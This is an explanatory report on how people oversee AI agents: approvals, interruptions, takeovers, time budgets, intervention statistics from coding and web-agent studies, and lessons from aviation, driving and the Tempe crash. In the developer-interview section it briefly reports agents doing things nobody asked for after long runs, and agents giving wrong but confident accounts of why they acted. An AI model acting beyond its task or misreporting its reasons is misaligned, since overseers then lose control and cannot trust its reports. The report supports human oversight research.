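# How people supervise, redirect and stop software operated by AI agents

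## How a person supervises software that an agent operates

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a user's goal by taking a series of actions in software, such as opening a website, filling in a form and submitting it. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves those actions to the user. People now let agents work in browsers, code repositories, mailboxes and company systems, often while doing something else. Agents still make mistakes, so users need a way to notice when a task is going wrong and change what happens next. Supervision here covers all of that work, from approving a single click to cancelling an order the next morning.

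*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists four components of an agent. The model decides what to do. The harness is the program around the model that runs its actions, asks the user for permission and passes on the user's messages. The tools are the services the model can use, such as a browser or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, accounts and networks it can reach. People can set limits at each component; for example, an agent with no access to a bank card cannot pay for anything, even if it badly misreads the request.

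### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two tickets to a science museum for Saturday afternoon from the museum's website. (This example is based on one that introduces the experiments in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026).) The agent works through the task in a cycle.

1. The agent reads the state of the software. The harness takes a screenshot of the browser and gives it to the model, together with the user's request and the record of earlier steps. Many interfaces also show the user the page in a live view.
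2. The model chooses an action, say a click on a date in the museum's calendar. Its request to the harness is a tool call. The user can read the call in the trace, the running record of steps, reasons and screenshots on the screen.
3. The harness runs the action. Depending on the settings, it may first show a permission prompt and wait, and a user who refuses at this point prevents the click altogether.
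4. The agent reads the result, usually a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again. If the user has typed a correction in the meantime, the model can take it into account before choosing the next action.

After each user message, the agent works until it judges the task complete or needs something from the user. This stretch of work is called a turn. The user can also supervise the agent before it starts, by editing its proposed plan, and after it finishes, by checking the result. Some products support nearly all of these forms of supervision. For example, the browser agent Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve a payment.

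In OpenAI's developer guide, the model doesn't control the browser directly. It returns mouse and keyboard actions, which the developer's application translates into browser input. An action can therefore be checked before it is carried out. Google's service for computer-using agents includes a safety system that examines each proposed action and marks it as allowed or as needing the user's confirmation. Clicking on a cookie banner is one example of an action that needs confirmation, so the user looking for museum tickets might have to approve a click before seeing any.

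The number of actions a person approves at once in such a check depends on the size of the tool call. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, and one call can then combine many actions, with loops and conditions. For example, a single call could choose the date, fill in the form and press "pay". A user who approves every call would then be approving a small program rather than a single click.

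### Supervisory control

Engineers called this division of labour supervisory control long before language models. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions and gets summaries back. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In their account, the person in every such system goes through a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. For the museum user, planning means choosing a day and a price, and learning might mean adding a standing instruction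 to avoid ticket resellers. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction is useful for agents because a user can easily see that the agent has landed on an odd page without knowing why it went there. Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, as does a user who relies on the trace.

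### Approving, watching and reviewing

A user can approve every action, watch and step in when needed, or review only the result. Approving every action gives the tightest control in theory, since an agent making a booking cannot even pick a date without permission. But a booking may take dozens of actions, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. A user who watches instead turns on auto-approve, which lets actions run without a prompt, and follows the trace or the live view. A user who reviews only the result can do something else while the agent works, then check the confirmation email. Users commonly mix these approaches, often sensibly, for instance by letting the agent browse freely but requiring a prompt before payment.

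Whether a person can practically watch an agent depends partly on how long it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, though the figure fell slightly afterwards. Watching a turn that long is much harder than watching the median one, and it defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

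Developers who use agents at work seem to have drawn that conclusion. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent live. They restricted what it could do and drafted plans with it beforehand, and they talked most about reviewing the output afterwards. The researchers suspect that live watching was unnecessary because the developers had cut the work into small pieces. Reviewing afterwards also suits code better than purchases, because code usually sits in a repository until somebody decides to use it, whereas a purchase has already been paid for by the time the confirmation arrives.

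Product defaults have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's current glossary for the product lists "auto mode" as the default starting mode in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In that mode, a second AI model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it classes as risky, and the user sees few prompts. Someone who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings therefore starts out as a watcher or a reviewer.

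Anthropic holds that good oversight does not require the user to approve every action, as long as the user can intervene when it matters. The company sells the agent and so has an interest in this view, but whether users can do so is the right question to examine.

### The forms an intervention can take

Suppose the agent has clicked on Sunday. The user may *interrupt* the agent, which means halting it before it finishes its turn. The browser stays on the calendar page and the agent waits for instructions.

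The user may also *redirect* the agent by changing its goal, constraints or method while the task continues. "Saturday, not Sunday" and "use the museum's own site, not this reseller" are both redirects. A redirect can follow an interrupt, but many harnesses also accept messages while the agent is running. Redirecting does not always work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had found that agents failed to get back on track after a correction, and preferred to halt the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

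In a *takeover*, the user performs actions in the software in place of the agent. For example, if the agent keeps missing the tiny arrows on a calendar, the user might click on Saturday themselves. The *handback* is when the user returns control to the agent. This step is easy to overlook, but the page has changed during the takeover, and an agent that continues from its earlier view of the page may undo the user's work.

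*Stopping* the agent means ending its activity, including any processes it has started. An interrupt may leave such a process running, for example a script that checks every minute for cheaper tickets.

The last form, *pushback*, comes after the agent's turn has ended. For example, the agent reports that it has bought two museum tickets, and the user replies that they are for the wrong day. Pushback can be a correction, a rejection or a report that something failed. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* treats this back-and-forth as the ordinary way to work on short tasks. The agent hands back something it believes works, and the user checks it and writes the next prompt. Correcting a draft of some code this way takes a little time, but pushback on the museum tickets may come too late to correct the mistake for free.

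### The time an intervention takes

Every intervention made while the agent is running follows the same steps. A sign of trouble appears, such as the word "Sunday" on the page. The user has to notice it and understand it, which includes working out that the agent made a mistake rather than, for example, finding the museum closed on Saturday. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put it, a person has to find and define a problem before taking control to correct it. The user then chooses a response and carries it out. Finally, the system has to carry out the user's instruction.

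Each step takes time, and together they have to fit into the time budget, the interval between the first sign of trouble and harm that nobody can undo. The condition for success is:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the system to halt < time budget*

Suppose an agent is buying non-refundable tickets and takes 40 seconds from choosing the wrong date to paying. A user who is watching notices the mistake after 15 seconds, takes 10 to understand it and 5 to press a key, and the harness takes 2 to halt the agent. The total is 32 seconds, so the agent stops before paying. A user who is reading email in another tab doesn't notice until 35 seconds have passed. The other steps take the same time, so the agent halts after 52 seconds, when it has already bought two tickets for Sunday, the wrong date. A faster stop button would not have helped, because even with an instant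 halt the total would have been 50 seconds.

How quickly an interruption takes effect depends on details that users seldom know. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to interrupt the agent. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while a typed correction waits until the tool calls in progress have finished, and the agent reads it before its next step. The wait hardly matters if the call is a single click, but if the call is a script that runs all the way to payment, the agent reads the correction too late to prevent the purchase. Escape can stop such a script partway, but it cannot recall a payment request that has already reached the seller's server.

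The budget on the right can also change. If the museum allows refunds for a week, the user has a week to correct a mistake. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can go back to an earlier version, but Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases. A permission prompt removes the time pressure entirely because the harness holds the payment until the user answers, though the user still has to notice that the prompt shows the wrong day.

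Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible, based on a sample of nearly a million calls by its business customers' agents and other users of its programming interface. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI model classified the calls and close to half came from software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse. The rate is also per call, and a task contains many calls. A task of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly across tasks, though they surely are not.

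Each later section covers a term of this sum or a way to lengthen the budget. The time to notice and understand depends on people's reasons for stepping in, their attention, the kind of error and what the interface shows. Plan review, permission prompts and the agent's questions give the user more time before an action. Redirection, takeover and stopping determine how fast a decision takes effect, and undo extends the budget after the action.

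The first two terms may grow as agents improve, even though the user has less to do and can concentrate on the exceptions. Bainbridge (1983) makes this argument about chemical plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which mostly means watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has happened, but an operator who no longer does the routine work loses practice and knows less about the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once has no time for this and acts on very little information.

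Bainbridge's remedies also depend on the time available. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If the process can run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. In between, well-practised responses may "buy time". Where a shutdown is simple and has only minor consequences, the machine should shut itself down. This isn't an option for an aircraft in the air, but it is for much agent work. A browser agent that halts between two clicks usually leaves nothing worse than an open page, so a user who suspects trouble can interrupt it first and work out what happened afterwards. The exception is an agent halfway through something that has to finish, such as moving a company's records from one database to another. A user who interrupts that leaves the system half-changed and, having watched none of the work, has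 little idea which records have moved.

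## When and why users step in

Most evidence on real interventions comes from logs. A log can show that a user pressed Escape after the ninth tool call and typed "wrong folder", but not when the user first saw the wrong folder or how many earlier mistakes went unnoticed. Any intervention rate therefore leaves out cases where someone should have stepped in but didn't.

### Auto-approve and interruptions in Claude Code

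Anthropic has by far the largest set of logs. For its autonomy study of February 2026, it analysed traffic from Claude Code and from agents that customers had built on its programming interface. For the customers' agents, it could see only single tool calls and could not reliably join them into sessions. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so the figures on interruptions all come from that product, whose users mostly write software. A Claude model classified the traffic. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions, but they checked some of the model's labels against internal data.

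Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic explains both trends as a single change in how users supervise the agent. If so, people who switch off the prompts don't necessarily care less about what it does. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

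This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same curves. Anthropic mentions two: experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and the default settings at the time started everyone off with approvals. The study counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it appeared on 18 February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged close to five a day. People who gave up after a week never reach that end of the curve, so some of the rise may come from differences between those who stay and those who leave, rather than from learning.

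People were less involved when customers' agents did harder work. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One reason Anthropic offers for the gap is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

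The study also sorted the reasons for stops, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
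| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the users' most common reason for interrupting clearly involves the agent getting something wrong or lacking something it needed. In 14% of interruptions, users already had enough help or wanted to test or deploy the code themselves. The table gives reasons for 92% of the agent's stops but only 68% of users' interruptions, so almost a third of interruptions have no published reason.

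### Does the agent or the user stop more often?

Accounts of the Anthropic study disagree about what Claude Code does "more than twice as often". The post makes two comparisons, and secondary reports tend to pick one. In the summary, Anthropic reports that on the hardest tasks Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often as humans interrupted it. In the body, it reports that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, for example, applies the phrase only to the difference between hard and easy tasks. Both comparisons can be true. The comparison with interruptions shows who takes the initiative, and the comparison between tasks shows whether the agent asks more when it has more reason to be unsure.

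Unlike Anthropic, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. To allow comparison with Anthropic, these figures cover only Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the data. The dataset comes from public code repositories whose developers installed a tool that records agent sessions and links them to the resulting code. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories.

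The two studies found similar interruption rates, 4.5% in Baumann and colleagues' data and 5% among new users in Anthropic's. They differ on how often the agent asks questions, and Baumann and colleagues call their low figure surprising. Different definitions could explain a good part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, which presents the user with a set of options. Their dataset contains 8,601 such calls for about 229,000 prompts, or just under 4%, so the published rate is probably based on calls to that tool. A plain sentence at the end of a turn, such as "Shall I deploy this now?", would then not count. Anthropic's list of the agent's reasons for stopping includes requests for credentials, test results and approval, which suggests a broader definition.

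The definition of an interruption matters too. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off at the tool call with which the agent leaves its planning mode and is about to start work. These calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often redirect the agent at this point, before it has changed any code. One could just as well say that the agent had stopped and shown its plan, and that the user had turned it down. If these cases moved from the users' column to the agent's, both rates would come to about 3.8% and the disagreement within SWE-chat would vanish. (This assumes that the 14.7% holds for the Claude Code sessions taken alone.)

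The two studies also sampled different populations. SWE-chat covers 589 users, mostly early adopters working in public, and about 16% of its sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. Anthropic's sample includes ordinary users of all kinds, including company staff working on private code. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in SWE-chat and 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and shorter tasks give an agent less to ask about. The kind of request also matters. Agents in SWE-chat asked questions in 6.8% of turns after a request to write code, but in 2.7% after a request to explain or test it. Anthropic's most striking figure covers only its most complex tasks, so a dataset full of short, simple requests could produce a different result even if the agent behaved identically in both. The models also changed between the two studies, though SWE-chat's rates stayed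 fairly steady from January to September 2026.

One known flaw in SWE-chat is that its recording tool saves a session only if the developer commits some of the result, so a user who interrupts the agent, gives up and discards everything leaves no record. Including these sessions would probably raise SWE-chat's interruption rate and widen the gap with Anthropic's figure.

### Most corrections come after the turn

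Users in SWE-chat mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They pushed back this way in 45.7% of turns, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Together, pushback and interruptions followed 50.2% of prompts.

Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies something specific ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the user refuses the work without saying what would be better ("undo that"). In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work ("I get a 404 now"). Requests for the next feature and questions about the code don't count. Pushback was most frequent, at 74%, in two groups of requests, one of which was work on the visible parts of a website or app, perhaps because anybody can see that a button is in the wrong place.

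The 45.7% figure is rough. A small language model labelled the messages, and in a test on 100 messages it agreed with human labels about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. It was also instructed to lean towards pushback when in doubt if the message contained words such as "undo" or "broken". Corrections include changes of mind ("on second thought, skip the tests"), which are not the agent's fault. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, users corrected finished work far more often than they stopped work in progress.

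Correcting an agent late is usually good enough for code. It is riskier when the agent books flights or buys things, and there is much less data on agents that work on the web.

### Taking over on the web

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. They built this dataset, CowCorpus, to train a model that predicts when a user will intervene. Each participant did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a browser extension, which highlighted each proposed action on the page. Participants could let the agent continue, pause it or take over, as often as they liked. They had up to three attempts at each task and chose which one to submit, so the dataset may leave out some of the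 agent's worst performances.

An intervention, in the study's terms, is an unbroken run of steps that the user performs, which makes it a takeover. The researchers describe each user with four measures:

- *Intervention frequency* is the number of interventions divided by all steps, the agent's and the user's together.
- *Intervention intensity* is the number of steps the user took divided by the number the agent took.
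- *Intervention position* is how far into the task the user's steps came on average, where 1 is the last step.
- *Handback rate* is the share of interventions after which the agent acted again.

Suppose buying the museum tickets takes ten steps. The agent opens the museum's site, dismisses the cookie banner and brings up the calendar for the wrong month. The user turns to the right month (step 4) and clicks on Saturday (step 5). The agent then selects adult tickets, sets the number to two and goes to the checkout. The user types in the card number (step 9) and presses "pay" (step 10).

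The user intervened twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 2/10, or 0.2. The user took four steps and the agent six, so the intensity is 4/6, or about 0.67. The user's steps came at positions 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 in the task, which average 0.7. The agent acted again after the first intervention but not after the second, so the handback rate is 1/2. For a real user, the researchers sum the counts across all of that person's tasks before dividing.

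Users who let the agent do everything except pay are taking a sensible precaution, but they lower the last measure, the handback rate, as much as users who give up on the agent in frustration. The measures also leave out users who pause the agent, read the page and let it carry on.

The paper's step totals are inconsistent. The text reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, but the averages per task, multiplied by 200 tasks of each kind, give about 2,640 and 500. The totals in the text imply about 54 human steps per 100 agent steps. The averages seem more reliable because they imply about 23 on the set tasks and 15 on the participants' own tasks, close to the intensities of 21.6% and 16.1% that the paper reports.

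By those averages, participants took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. Their steps took up about 24 of the 117 seconds in a set task, but they still had to watch each step during the rest. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, they answered 4.05 on average on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

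Guo and colleagues found that participants stepped in for three reasons. They corrected errors, such as when the agent picked a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or kept repeating a useless action. They also stepped in when the agent ignored a preference they had stated, such as shoes "under $100", or went against one they hadn't. People who asked for toothpaste, for example, realised they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. Finally, they helped when the agent couldn't handle part of the website, such as a drop-down menu or captcha, or took over early to prevent a mistake they had seen before and might not be able to reverse.

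The toothpaste case suggests that better models will not remove the need for users to intervene. The agent made no mistake that it could have detected from the request. A more capable agent might guess the brand from past orders or ask about it, but a user who discovers a preference halfway through will still need a way to express it.

The researchers used the four measures to sort participants into four styles of intervention. *Takeover* users intervened seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. *Hands-on* users intervened often and fairly late, took many steps, and sometimes gave control back. *Collaborative* users made short interventions earlier in the task and consistently gave control back. *Hands-off* users let the agent do most tasks alone. The researchers left this group out of their prediction model because it contained no interventions to predict.

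These styles describe the 20 people studied and may not apply to users in general. The researchers set the sorting method to produce four groups, and it would have done so with almost any data. Some groups also had very little data; the takeover group supplied only 11 intervention steps for training the prediction model. There is stronger evidence that people intervened at quite different rates even when they had the same ten tasks and the same agent.

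### What developers go by

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could explain why a user who saw the trace chose not to read it, which logs can't show. They all used agents at least weekly for professional work, 12 of them daily, and they described four forms of oversight.

*A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent before it starts. One developer would write the few crucial lines of code themselves when the agent's plan kept missing the point. *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent as it works, and *post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result. These categories partly reflect the interview questions, since the researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work. Still,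 much of what the developers regarded as oversight happened before the agent started the task, so a count of interruptions would not include it.

The few times the developers watched an agent live, they relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with many rounds, rather than reading each step. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. These cues are easy to check and should work reasonably well for an agent that is stuck or has lost track of its instructions, but an agent that does the wrong thing quickly and neatly triggers neither. Reading the agent's reasons was not a reliable check either. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something around 10% of the time, and said it sounded just as confident in those cases.

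Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the result. They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they mostly trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, which seems fair. But the habits also affect which faults users correct. A developer who looks at test results instead of code won't notice a fault that no test covers.

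The developers reviewed the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Pushing back on the agent also created extra work that logs don't capture, because some developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix in case the agent had changed other parts of the code.

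### Does more interruption mean better supervision?

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. In the same study, it reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It interprets this as people granting more autonomy and getting better results. Both interpretations may well be correct. But if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the rate alone is weak evidence of how well people supervise.

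Users who interrupt an agent equally often may supervise it very differently. Suppose two users each watch 100 turns, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and each interrupts nine times, a rate of 9%. One stops the agent at eight of the ten mistakes and once by accident. The other stops it at two mistakes and interrupts seven times because it is slow. Distinguishing them requires knowing how many mistakes there were, how many the user caught, and whether the user caught them before any lasting harm. Neither the Anthropic study nor SWE-chat measures this. The second user is plausible, since about 17% of interruptions in Claude Code occurred because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

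A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), offers some evidence about who supervises well. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier rated how well the user in each session seemed to understand the task. The agent typically took 12 actions after a prompt from an expert and about five after one from a novice. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while the other groups did so in 5% to 7% of theirs.

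The people who knew most about the task let the agent do more between messages and rescued it more often when it went wrong. That fits the idea that good supervision consists of fewer and better interventions, but the study can't establish it. The classifier identified experts partly by whether they corrected Claude rather than the other way round, and the measure of trouble counted pushback as a sign of failure. Because corrections helped define both expertise and trouble, the study can't isolate their effect.

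SWE-chat shows more directly that frequent pushback doesn't mean thorough checking. Users pushed back on roughly 46% of turns regardless of how much of the code the agent had written, including in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept. Yet when Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code, vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 flagged vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, almost four times the 0.12 where a human had written all the code. The scanner is a crude measure, and a single rule about the configuration of automated builds produced a third of its findings.

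An absence of interruptions is just as hard to interpret. A hands-off user in CowCorpus may have followed every step and found nothing to correct, or may have been looking at another tab. Only the first would have noticed the agent clicking on Sunday, but both score zero on frequency and intensity.

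## Why people stop watching reliable automation

A hands-off user who switches to another tab has stopped watching the automation, a behavior researchers have studied in radar operators, pilots and drivers since the 1940s. The word "inattention" covers several different problems. A person's attention may fade over a long watch, or they may turn to another task because the automation rarely needs attention. Either way, they notice trouble late. A person who keeps watching can still lose track of what the automation is doing or be wrong about which mode it is in. They may see the trouble in time but need longer to understand it.

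### Long watches

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps. They had to report when it jumped twice as far, which happened rarely. Their accuracy fell by about 10% within the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. In later tests with simulated radar displays, people also took longer to respond to the signals they did catch.

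A telephone call partway through Mackworth's test restored performance for a while, which suggests that the participants could still see the double jumps but had stopped paying close attention. The same decline could affect someone who tries to watch one of the longest agent turns. But Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do and were trying to watch the clock, so the test can't explain why a user opens their email five minutes into a task.

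### Reliable automation and a second task

That behaviour is closer to what psychologists call complacency, which means checking automation too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested it with a simple flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and changed over time for others.

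After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So people became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. Some of this complacency is sensible, since a person with three tasks should spend the least time on the one that seldom needs attention. It becomes a mistake when the rare failure does more harm than the saved time is worth.

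### Looking without following

Besides watching the screen, people supervising automation need situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness in a navigation task. Participants worked with different amounts of automation from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

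Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Those working with heavier automation could still report the basic facts on the display, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

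In the same way, a user might be able to name every page a browser agent has visited without knowing why it went there.

### Which mode the automation is in

An airliner's flight management system can control the aircraft in many modes, each with its own targets for speed, height or direction. The system sometimes changes modes without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a certain height. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined how well pilots kept track of the modes. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown such cockpits in regular service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft.

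Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines back towards takeoff power unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, and three of them realised what they had missed when the researchers asked about it directly. Only five of the 20 could name both of the main mode indications that should appear during the takeoff roll.

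Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display where the indication had disappeared. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing an indication from a display may be a poor way to signal a fault.

The pilots described the aborted takeoff rather than carrying it out, so a few might have done better with their hands on the throttles. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, so they weren't generally incompetent. Some could recite the relevant facts about the system but couldn't apply them in the situation, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

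*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what comes next. All three can occur with a coding agent. A user might think the agent is only planning when it can edit files. They might know that it is in auto mode but expect a prompt before every deletion, or might approve a plan without realising that the approval also starts the work. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode*, describe these problems as a consequence of flexibility. Extra modes let people choose the best way to do a task, but also give them more to learn and keep track of.

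### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of how quickly people can retake control come from studies of automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the moment the car asked the driver to take over, or a critical event such as an obstacle ahead appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to regain control. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

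Comparisons within the same study show what changed the time:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request to take over rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | 0.29 seconds slower |

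The first row reflects the fact that drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Takeover time therefore depends on how quickly drivers think they need to act, as well as how quickly they can. The average also makes drivers look safer than they are, because a few take much longer than the rest and the calculation leaves out anyone who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow driver is in no danger.

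Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers under heavy mental load or time pressure sometimes reacted quickly by braking or steering dangerously hard. A driver can have hands and feet back on the controls before knowing what is in the next lane.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how much time a car should give the driver to take over. Driving researchers measure this time budget from when the car asks for help, not from the first sign of trouble. Many experiments used a budget of seven seconds. In one, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given seven seconds acted after 2.89 seconds on average but still had low situation awareness.

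Researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allow the comparison, drivers took back the controls after an average of 2.65 seconds, which left 6.00 seconds, or more than two-thirds of the recommended budget. Drivers need that time to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre, with a safety margin. A very long budget may cause problems, since drivers can mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm.

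Better awareness doesn't guarantee a better takeover either. In the experiments described in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), more aware drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not consistently take over sooner or more safely. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more for the quality of the takeover. A supervisor who knows what is happening may still respond badly if they have too much to deal with at once.

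### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to step in if necessary (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

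The automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, it detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in such an emergency and relied on the operator to act. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, the car alerted the operator one second later, about 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

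The alert left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data, so she could not have reacted in time by waiting for it. Watching the road would have given her several seconds, and NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

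The investigators ruled out fatigue and inexperience as factors, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. The half-hour decline in Mackworth's clock test doesn't explain her distraction well, because she had stopped watching a car that could usually drive itself and turned to something else, rather than trying to watch and failing.

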